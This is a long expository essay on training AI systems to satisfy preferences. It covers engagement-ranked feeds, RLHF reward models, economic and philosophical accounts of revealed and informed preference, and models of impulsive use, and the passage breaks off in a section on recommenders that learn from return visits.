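# Preference satisfaction as a training objective, and where it departs from what people value

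## How preferences become a training objective

Training an AI system for preference satisfaction means training it to raise some measure of what people choose, rate highly or say they like. A recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or goods a person sees, learns mainly from clicks, watch time and other behaviour. A chatbot learns in part from people who read two of its answers and pick the better one. The practice rests on an assumption, common in economics and some moral philosophy, that people are better off when they get more of what they prefer. Critics dispute this assumption for several reasons, some of which conflict.

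Suppose a woman opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to stay for twenty minutes. She stays for two hours, and at breakfast she says she regrets it. The app's log shows two hours of watching, with most of the videos played to the end, but it doesn't include her original plan or her regret. What should the system learn from that evening? Perhaps she likes these videos, since she could have stopped at any moment. Perhaps she would like help stopping. Or perhaps she enjoyed herself, and the regret is only the sort of thing people say after a late night.

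Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people for a week and collected surveys on 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night. The sample is small and mostly undergraduates, but the result bears on the woman's case because the stronger predictor depends on how long people meant to stay, which a watch log doesn't record. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) analyzed 34,000 smartphone screenshots and also found that both intention and time spent predicted regret. Of its seven categories of activity, people most regretted viewing recommended content, which a ranker chooses.

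### How a feed ranker works

A feed ranker uses the log to estimate, for each candidate item, the chance that the viewer will take each of several actions. It multiplies each chance by a fixed weight, adds the results and sorts the items by their totals. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, call this engagement-based ranking, where engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time or replies. They cite a 2021 report that TikTok's ranker predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

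X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its feed, which shows how posts are scored. The documentation describes a model that predicts engagement probabilities for each post and a final score that combines them by weight. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the January 2026 release used these predictions instead of hand-engineered features, so most of what counts as quality in the ranking now comes from users' behaviour. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a technical reading of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions per post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists some of the weights: around 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Unwelcome actions carry negative weights, such as −234 for a report.

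The example below uses two posts from accounts a viewer follows, a photograph of a garden and an argument about a local election. The weights are X's from August, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: chance | Photograph: points | Argument: chance | Argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.300 |
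| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.197 | | 0.313 |

The argument ranks first, although the viewer is less than a third as likely to like it as to like the photograph. If the reply weight were below about 2.1, the photograph would rank first for the same viewer. X's code then adjusts the totals; for example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score. About 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates reach the screen.

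Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take an action, rather than a count of past actions, and according to the code it also compensates for how common the action is. People report posts so seldom that a small weight on reports would never affect the order. A weight therefore mixes a judgement of value with a correction for frequency, and the published number does not separate the two. JOPR accordingly warns against reading the weights as X's estimate of how much each action reveals about a user's wishes, with one copied link worth forty likes. The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the public code, Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December.

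Elon Musk, who owns X, has said that the aim is to "maximise unregretted user-seconds", according to Telangana Today's *Elon Musk says X will open its algorithm to public* (2026). That goal would suit the woman at breakfast. In an earlier post, reported in Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*, he complained that negativity "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time". But the formula does not seem to predict regret directly. The nearest predictions that JOPR lists are for "not interested", mute, block and report. Each of those requires a deliberate tap at the time, which someone who watches happily until one in the morning and regrets it later does not make.

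### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Chatbot developers can ask people directly which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers use pairs because people often find it easier to compare answers than to score them, and their comparisons are more reliable, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. The labels may also come from experts, other AI models or automatic checks.

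Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the method, describes the common way to build one: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add a part that outputs one score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

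P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the model gives a 50% probability that a person chooses A. This rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

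The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would leave every predicted choice the same. A high score therefore means that people would tend to pick this answer over the alternatives, though all of them could be bad. A comparison can't show that both answers would leave the reader worse off. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. A 73% preference for A may come from a hundred people who each lean mildly towards A, or from 73 who firmly want A and 27 who firmly want B.

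In the last stage, the chatbot is trained against the reward model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward of the chatbot's answers minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from the model it started as. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to that starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β at 1, the trained chatbot gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who preferred A. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time. Training can thus turn a moderate majority into a near-certainty, even when the reward model has described the majority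 correctly.

Recent models still use this recipe. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, describes a reward model fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and calls its score a proxy for answer quality. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that engineers train a system to raise as a stand-in for what they want. The weighted sum in a feed is also a proxy objective, and both are subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target.

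### Preference, utility and well-being

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) counts any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking, including automatic ones. The woman's pull towards the next video is a preference in this broader sense, but it may be only an impulse under the narrower definition.

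Economists infer a revealed preference from what a person does, such as clicking, watching or buying, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, in a survey, a rating or a comparison. An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they had the relevant knowledge and thought clearly. Feeds mostly use revealed preferences and RLHF mostly uses stated ones, though the person who compares two answers for a developer is often not the person who will later use the chatbot. Franklin and colleagues note that recommender systems have largely dropped ratings because they predicted behaviour less well. This is unsurprising, since the industry relies on accuracy metrics, which score how well a system predicts what users do.

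Utility is a number that represents how highly a person ranks an option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the theorems behind this idea, the best known of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorems show that if a person's ranking obeys certain axioms of consistency, numbers can represent it. These numbers don't measure how much an option benefits the person. If someone ranks watching another video above sleep, the video has the higher utility, even if staying up harms them.

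The same paper finds that feeds and chatbots share one model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the chance that a person picks an option grows with the exponential of its expected utility, so people usually choose what they rank highest but sometimes make mistakes. For two options, this is again the Bradley-Terry formula. The model treats mistakes as noise that averages out over many choices, but mistakes that always run in the same direction, such as staying longer than one meant to, do not average out.

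Well-being, which economists call welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to the preference satisfaction theory, well-being is getting what one prefers. If the theory is true, a system that correctly measures and satisfies a person's preferences has done all it can for that person's well-being. If it is false, we would still need to check whether satisfying those preferences is good for the person, even if the system measured them perfectly.

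### Where the signal and the person's good can part

Four inferences lead from the two hours in the log to the woman's well-being, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The signal may not express a preference. The next video starts by itself, and a person half asleep lets it run. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of the 2023 formula, warned that ranking by passive actions such as pausing over a post amplifies material that people cannot help staring at. More data of the same kind will not settle the question. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it, unless the observer adds assumptions about how people ought to choose. Two hours of watching fit a woman who is getting what she wants, and they fit one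 who is failing to.

2. The preference may rest on ignorance or haste. A person comparing two medical answers picks the more confident one and misses the error in it. The comparison reports a real preference, which the same person would reverse on learning of the error. Philosophers and economists usually describe the corrected preference as the one a person would have with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. But as Franklin and colleagues point out, some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so the choice of conditions is itself something about which people have preferences.

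3. An informed preference may not serve the person who has it. Suppose the woman knew exactly what a late night would cost her and stayed up to support a friend's live broadcast. She got what she preferred, with her eyes open, and the benefit may have gone entirely to the friend.

4. The system may change the preference. After some months of such evenings she may prefer short videos to the novels she used to read, and the regret may stop. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person prefers that comes from using the system. Franklin and colleagues describe influence running both ways: preferences shape behaviour, and behaviour often comes first and gives rise to new preferences. A ranker could then serve her new tastes perfectly and still have failed the person who opened the app in the first month.

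People who agree on these methods still disagree about what the system should learn from her evening. Some hold that choice is the best available guide to a person's good, so two hours of watching outweigh a remark at breakfast. Others answer that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, and that the system should give more weight to what she says on reflection. Still others argue that satisfying even a preference that survives reflection can leave her no better off, so her well-being needs its own measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target and that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant.

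## The case for giving people what they choose

The woman's remark at breakfast committed her to nothing, and people often say things they never act on. Economists who treat choice as the best guide to a person's good distrust such talk, so they study what people choose rather than what they say.

### Choice as the measure of welfare

In 1938 Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which most economists of the time thought nobody could measure. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, he wanted to derive the theory of demand from restrictions on observable choices alone, the best known of which is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper spends £52 on four films and two books in a week when two films and three books would have cost £46. The shopper could have afforded the second bundle, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first.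 Prices then change, and the shopper buys the second bundle for £38 although the first now costs £36. The axiom rules out this pair of purchases, which no stable preference between the bundles can explain.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a condition that covers whole chains of such choices, and showed that anyone who meets it buys as if maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, which gave a programme that began as an attempt to do without utility a way to calculate it. Economists now use these functions to predict what people will choose from options they have not yet faced. A ranker has the same task when someone uploads a new video.

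Predicting people's choices doesn't by itself show how well off they are. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, a response to colleagues who wanted psychology and brain science to inform economics, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) held that welfare, as economists use the word, means what a person would choose. An economist comparing two policies asks which one people would pick, and leaves it to therapists to ask whether people would be happier with different tastes. On this account, the woman's regret counts only if it affects what she does. It might lead her to pay for an app blocker or delete her account, and either choice would count as much as her choice to watch.

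Her choices could then conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) extends the choice-based approach to people whose decisions vary with timing or presentation. Roughly, its criterion ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the woman sets a blocker in the afternoon and overrides it at midnight, she has chosen both ways, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other unless there is some reason to disregard one of the choices.

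Gul and Pesendorfer's position is hard to refute partly because it defines welfare as what people choose. Choice then tracks welfare by definition, which is no help to anyone worried about how the woman's life is going. Answering that worry requires a moral argument.

### Preference autonomy

The economist John Harsanyi argued for giving people what they choose in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. His principle of preference autonomy holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He arrived at it by rejecting two other views. The first was the hedonist view that a life should be judged by its pleasures and pains. Harsanyi objected that someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive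 Goods* adds that people want real love and real success, and would refuse an illusion that felt exactly the same. The second was the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that certain mental states, such as those of friendship or the enjoyment of art, have worth in themselves. Harsanyi replied that people plainly don't live only for such states, that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they should, and that the test for which states qualify is extremely unclear.

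His complaint against Moore applies to anyone who designs a feed. A designer who weights gardening videos above arguments about elections because they seem more worthwhile is imposing one idea of a good life on hundreds of millions of people, many of whom have their own. Thoma (2020) describes a corresponding ideal of anti-paternalism among economists, which holds that they should not impose their own idea of what is good for a person and should override that person's views only to serve the interests of others. A designer could accept this without believing that well-being consists in satisfied preferences, simply by doubting that running a video app gives anyone the authority to decide what is good for its users.

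Another argument, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, is that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. The app's designer doesn't know that the woman has Friday off, or that the videos take her mind off an illness. Even an outsider who did know might wrong her by overriding her choice. Harsanyi mentions that Freud, in his painful last illness, refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A doctor who drugged him anyway would have reduced his pain but treated his judgement about his own life as worthless.

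Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should go by people's informed preferences, not by whatever they happen to want. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works better than A. Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi does not count compulsive hand-washing as a real preference, and he excludes malicious preferences from what society should promote. A drug addict's real preference depends on the addict's own careful judgement. If the addict concludes that stopping would be better, and shows that this is serious by seeking medical help, then stopping is the real preference, even if the addict usually gives in to the urge.

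The correction always comes from the person's own deeper preferences. James Mirrlees, another economist in Sen and Williams's volume, says much the same about planners, who may depart from someone's tastes only if they have some basis for saying that the person would come to agree once they fully understood the matter. He adds that there may be good reasons to adopt procedures that respect people's preferences even when those preferences are mistaken. So preference autonomy doesn't straightforwardly support relying on the watch log, because if the woman's regret is her considered judgement, Harsanyi's principle supports relying on the regret instead.

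### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a similar idea in a proposal for AI in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to cover everything a person cares about, including other people and the distant future.

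The mathematical version is an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, updates these probabilities as the person acts, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

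Here is how that might work at one in the morning, with invented numbers. The machine starts with a 50% probability that the woman is glad to be watching and a 50% probability that she wants to stop. On a night like this, a glad viewer would watch for two hours 90% of the time, and one who wanted to stop would still watch that long 60% of the time. She has watched for two hours, so the probability that she is glad rises to 60%. Another video is worth 1 to her if she is glad and −1 if she wants to stop. Pausing to ask would irritate her, which we count as −0.1, and we assume for now that she would answer truthfully and act on her answer.

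| Action | If she is glad | If she wants to stop | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the next video | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| End the session | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask whether to go on | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The machine prompts her to choose whether to continue, and would keep doing so until it assigned a probability above 90% to her being glad. It would prompt her even if half of those who wanted to stop pressed "continue" anyway, because the expected value of asking would still be 0.3. A ranker that maximises watching would play the next video, since a pause can only give her a chance to leave. The ranker also uses probabilities, but they concern what she will do, so it can assign a 97% probability to her watching the next video without estimating whether she wants to.

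The result depends heavily on the 60% chance that someone who wants to stop keeps watching anyway. If the designers set that chance to zero, as a strict believer in revealed preference might, the assistance machine would treat two hours of watching as proof that she is glad, and would play video after video exactly as the ranker does. Boltzmann rationality has a parameter for how reliably choices reflect preferences. At zero, choices are random and carry no information, and as the parameter rises they become perfect evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers on recommender systems simply assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. Russell's proposal improves on click-maximising only to the extent that its designers better understand how people fail to do what they want, and they can't learn that from clicks alone.

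### Why engineers like behavioural data

Engineers also have practical reasons to learn from behaviour. Suppose a platform shows 200 posts a day to each of 50 million people. Every day it collects ten billion records of what they did, at almost no extra cost and without interrupting anyone. If it also asks one user in a thousand a survey question and 2% answer, it gets a thousand replies, or one for every ten million records. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they have more time or stronger complaints.

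Predictions about behaviour are also easy to test. A prediction that the woman will finish a video can be checked within minutes. Engineers can randomly assign users to two versions of a ranker and compare their behaviour within days. Checking whether one version makes people's lives go better might take years, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Platforms can also use behavioural data to make a case to the public, as Instagram has with its figures on chronological feeds.

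Data that are easy to collect may reveal little about how strongly people want something. Harsanyi himself thought people show this by the risks they will take, and gave the example of someone who risks death to escape a despotic government that has barred them from university. Buying a blocker costs at least a little money, but tapping on the next video involves almost no effort or risk, so even a billion taps are weak evidence of how much anyone wanted to watch.

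### Choosing from commitment

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) attacked the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop torture because news of it makes you miserable, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare is at stake. If the news leaves you no worse off but you try to stop torture because you think it is wrong, you are acting from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they expect to leave them worse off than another available one. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's point that choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations", with personal welfare only one of them, and a log of choices doesn't record which consideration prevailed.

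Sen concluded that a single preference ranking doesn't describe a person fully enough, and proposed metarankings, which rank the preference rankings a person might have. The woman might act on a ranking that puts videos above sleep, but place that ranking below one that puts sleep first in her metaranking.

Defenders of preference satisfaction can accommodate much of this. Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* that preferences in economics are and should be rankings in light of everything the person thinks relevant, including duties. On that definition, commitments help shape preferences. Harsanyi also insisted that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. Suppose someone reads a long report on a famine every week out of a sense of duty and enjoys none of it. It seems right that a feed aimed at the reader's preferences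 would keep these reports, even though one aimed at the reader's pleasure would drop them.

This reply, though, gives up the claim that people are better off because they get what they choose, since the famine reader may not be. Someone who defends choice out of respect for people's aims can easily accept that. Gul and Pesendorfer can too, because they never used "welfare" to mean anything beyond choice. A company that says its feed is good for its users, and offers their continued use as proof, would find it harder to accept.

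### Choosing on a mistaken belief

Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs, because people choose according to both what they want and what they believe about the options. Beck illustrates this with an example from Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. It would be a mistake to conclude that Sam prefers wasabi and serve more of it. Similarly, if someone taps a headline that promises news of a missing child and the article turns out to be an advertisement, the tap doesn't show that they wanted an advertisement. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He argued that its defenders had mistaken a fair demand that economic theories be testable for a demand that economists never refer to subjective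 states.

The usual models of consumer choice avoid the problem by assuming that buyers know what they are buying. That may be reasonable for a weekly shop, but it is much less so when people ask a chatbot a medical question, because they ask when they don't know the answer. Thoma has developed a more careful defence, which builds beliefs into the description of the options. On this account, Sam chose "what looks like avocado cream", and that choice revealed a real preference. Thoma's rule is to include a believed feature whenever the person would choose differently without it. Beck objects that this rule relies on the preferences the defence was meant to do without. Sam would choose differently if the flavour were different, but not if the tub were another colour, and the obvious explanation is that Sam has preferences about flavour and none about the colour of tubs.

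Choices can also show what people believe. At eleven o'clock an economist could offer the woman a small prize for predicting when she will stop, too small to affect when she does. If she predicts twenty past eleven and stops at one, her choices show that she was wrong about herself, without anyone having to ask how she felt. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that, with added assumptions, economists can infer from choices both what people prefer and how they fail to get it. They also argue that no analysis of welfare can rest on choice alone, because the added assumptions must come from another source.

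The objection therefore defeats the idea that a preference is just a pattern of choices. It is a much weaker objection to Russell's view, which treats behaviour only as evidence, and his machine could in principle assign probabilities to what people believe as well as what they want. Hausman rejects the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction, but still defends using preferences as evidence of what benefits people. They are good evidence when people are choosing for their own benefit and are good judges of it. Someone picking a familiar comedy for a free evening meets both conditions, but someone comparing two confident medical answers fails the second if they can't tell which contains the error.

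## The case that behaviour misreports what people want

A person can believe that people should get what they prefer and still distrust the watch log. On this view, the preferences of the woman with the video app are fine, but something else kept her watching, so a system that learns from the log will learn the wrong preferences.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this failure. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host can't tell from this whether the guest loves crisps and the bowl should be refilled, or whether the guest hopes the host will put it somewhere else. Kleinberg and his colleagues assume that the platform, like the host, only wants to please, so greed does not cause the mistake. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would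 make the same mistake if it learned from the same clicks.

### Two selves and one session

The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share control of a stream of items such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, and that time is worth W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content and q its span.

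A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. Since there is a 1 − q chance that this phase ends after any given item, it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but it cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them loses W. Adding the phases together gives

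utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects the utility to be positive.

Let W = 1, v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0. On average, the user watches five items and gains 2 from each, for a total utility of 10. Now suppose the platform's engineers test three changes to the feed.

| Feed | v | q | p | Session length | Utility |
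|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More to be interested in | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Each change doubles the session length. The first also doubles the user's utility, while the other two halve it, and engineers who see only session lengths can't tell which change they have made. The padded feed harms even a user with perfect self-control, who would still sit through it, as they might sit through a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises engagement serves the user worse than some other content would, it must either be more moreish than that content or have a longer span and a lower value.

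Suppose the engineers keep making the third feed harder to put down. At p = 0.9, the average session is 14 items long and the utility is 1. At p = 10/11, the session is 15 items long and the utility is zero. If p rises any further, the user stops opening the app and session length drops from 15 to zero, even though every test up to that point had looked like a success. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

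This prediction depends on users knowing their own weakness. At p = 0.92 a user loses an average of 1.5 per visit, but one who believed that p was 0.9 would expect to gain 1 and would keep coming back. The model leaves such people out because it assumes that users estimate their expected utility accurately. It also leaves out habit, since p, q and v stay the same however often a user visits.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Content that grips people is often more enjoyable too, so suppose that v = 3 + p. Utility then rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from zero to 0.55, and falls to zero only when p reaches about 0.94. The best feed for the user has sessions of about six items, while the feed that maximises engagement has sessions of nearly twenty. An engineer who kept increasing session length would therefore make the feed better for the user up to about six items and worse after that.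 In the model, engagement is a fair guide throughout if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. An app for piano lessons might come close to meeting these conditions, but a feed that puts a friend's wedding next to celebrity gossip does not.

### Telling the feeds apart

The platform can't see p, q or v, but it can look for traces of them, such as the difference between how long people meant to stay and how long they stayed. In the model, users want 1/(1 − q) items and watch p/(1 − p) more than they want, so the excess depends only on moreishness. This fits the week of surveys by Ahmed and colleagues, in which overstaying predicted regret better than session length did. The excess would still be a poor target, because it would also be zero for a feed that nobody opens.

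Interrupting people can also help identify moreish content. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a suggestion to take a break, which takes as long as an item, is worth nothing, appeals to no one's impulses and leaves the reflective self's interest unchanged. Mixing two kinds of content averages their p, q and v. On the feed that is harder to put down, the breaks cut the average session from 10 items to 8.6 and raise utility from 5 to 6.4. On the original feed, they lengthen the session slightly, from 5 items to 5.6, and lower utility from 10 to 9.4. A sharp drop in viewing after the breaks are introduced is therefore a sign of moreish content. The opposite test is to switch on autoplay. If this lengthens gossip viewing far more than science viewing, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

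The platform can also count its visitors. If people differ in what else they could be doing, a more moreish feed drives away those with better alternatives and keeps the others on for longer. Average session length rises among the remaining users while their number falls, and an engineer who looks only at those users will miss the decline.

The number of videos an app offers at once also matters, because each thumbnail may tempt the impulsive self. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, at least one of five will tempt it 67% of the time. But more options also make it likelier that the reflective self finds something good, so an intermediate number serves the user best. In the examples that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the number that maximises engagement tends to be higher than this, although they also construct a case where it is lower.

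All of these tests rely on someone's prior assumption about how a break or a thumbnail affects people. The model is limited as evidence about real platforms because it doesn't include measurements of p and q from an actual feed. It does show that a platform with good intentions and unlimited data on session lengths could still make its users worse off. Whether real feeds do this is an empirical question, which is why Milli and colleagues asked users what they thought of the posts they were shown when they audited Twitter.

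### Why accuracy metrics share the fault

A better predictor would not help the platform here. A system could correctly forecast that each of the three altered feeds would hold the user for ten items on average, yet fail to detect that one of them was worth 20 to the user and the other two only 5.

The usual way to test a recommender makes it hard to notice when people's behaviour differs from what they want. Engineers hide part of the record of what people clicked, bought or rated, train the system on the rest, and score it by how well it predicts the hidden part. If people clicked on things they regretted, the system scores higher for predicting those clicks than for offering something better.

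The test's second weakness is that it gives no credit for suggesting things people would have loved but didn't know about, and this would remain true even if people never regretted anything. Suppose a reader has bought nine crime novels by the same author and is about to buy the tenth. A recommender that puts the tenth novel at the top of the list predicts the purchase perfectly but changes nothing, since the reader would have bought it anyway. A recommender that suggests a novelist the reader has never heard of and would have loved scores zero, because the record contains no such purchase.

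Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan made this complaint in a short 2006 paper, *Being Accurate Is Not Enough*. They imagined a travel recommender that listed only places the user had already visited. It might score very well by ranking those places in the user's exact order of preference, but it would be useless for planning a holiday. They also objected that the standard metrics score items one at a time, although people receive a list. Ten books by one author can make a bad list even if each is a good suggestion. Researchers then worked largely with ratings, which at least record an opinion. Recommenders now learn mostly from behaviour, so a high score can also mean that the system is good at predicting lapses.

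*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) analyses a platform that ranks items by predicted engagement because it has no data on utility. In its model, this can leave users much worse off. The platform can avoid most of this loss without measuring utility. Since it shows several items at once, it can include a few risky ones, which most people will ignore and some will value highly, alongside the popular ones. An accuracy metric would count most of the risky items as errors, but they help users discover what suits them, and engagement falls only slightly in the short term. If the platform weighs the future almost as heavily as the present, both utility and engagement come close to their maximum.

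Accuracy is still useful, because a system that can't predict anything about a reader is unlikely to find them a good book, and a sudden drop in accuracy may reveal a bug. It becomes a problem when engineers choose between two competent systems based on which better predicts what people would have done.

### What no amount of behaviour can show

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the difficulty extends beyond session lengths. They model a person as two functions. A reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. A planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's biases, lapses and limits. An observer has to infer both functions from the behaviour.

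Their first theorem is that any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line. Given some behaviour, choose the planner that produces it whatever the person wants. Here are three accounts of the woman's evening that fit everything she did:

- She wanted each thing she did at the moment she did it, and carried it out perfectly.
- She wanted nothing, and watched for two hours anyway.
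- She wanted the opposite of everything she did, and failed at every step.

They are all absurd, and they all predict tomorrow evening equally well. Scientists often deal with absurd hypotheses with Occam's razor, preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, and find that the absurd accounts are simpler because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of the woman has to specify how strongly each of her biases acts on her and when, which makes it longer. Every sensible account also has a mirror image, in which all the wants are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two are about equally long, so comparing their lengths can't show whether she likes the videos or hates them. Armstrong and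 Mindermann argue that sensible accounts are longer but don't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as a recommender with a perfect accuracy score would. Acting on a guess is also very risky, because whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes its performance at least half as bad as the worst possible.

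Their example for a single decision is a poker hand. Alice has strong cards, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Anyone who knew Alice would soon work out which aim she had by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but they would be relying heavily on what they already believe about how people behave.

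People constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that a machine needs some of them too, since it can't learn them by observation alone. Their result therefore still allows machines to learn from behaviour, but only with assumptions that whoever builds the system has to choose.

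Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, so items watched after the reflective self has had enough are worth nothing. Suppose we count the impulsive self's enjoyment instead, and value each of those extra items at 2. The feed that was harder to put down is then worth 15 to the user instead of 5, which makes it better than the starting point. The user's behaviour during the session can't tell us which valuation is right. What she says the next morning might, but only if we have already decided to trust that more than her behaviour.

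### Inferring the reflective self from return visits

One proposal is to look at behaviour that people control more deliberately. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that people may stay in an app on impulse but tend to keep returning over the long run only if it benefits them. The title refers to psychologists' terms for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). All four researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

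They model a person's visits as a Hawkes process, a kind of random process in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and aftershocks. Every session in the past adds two terms to the rate at which the person returns:

a₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + a₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)

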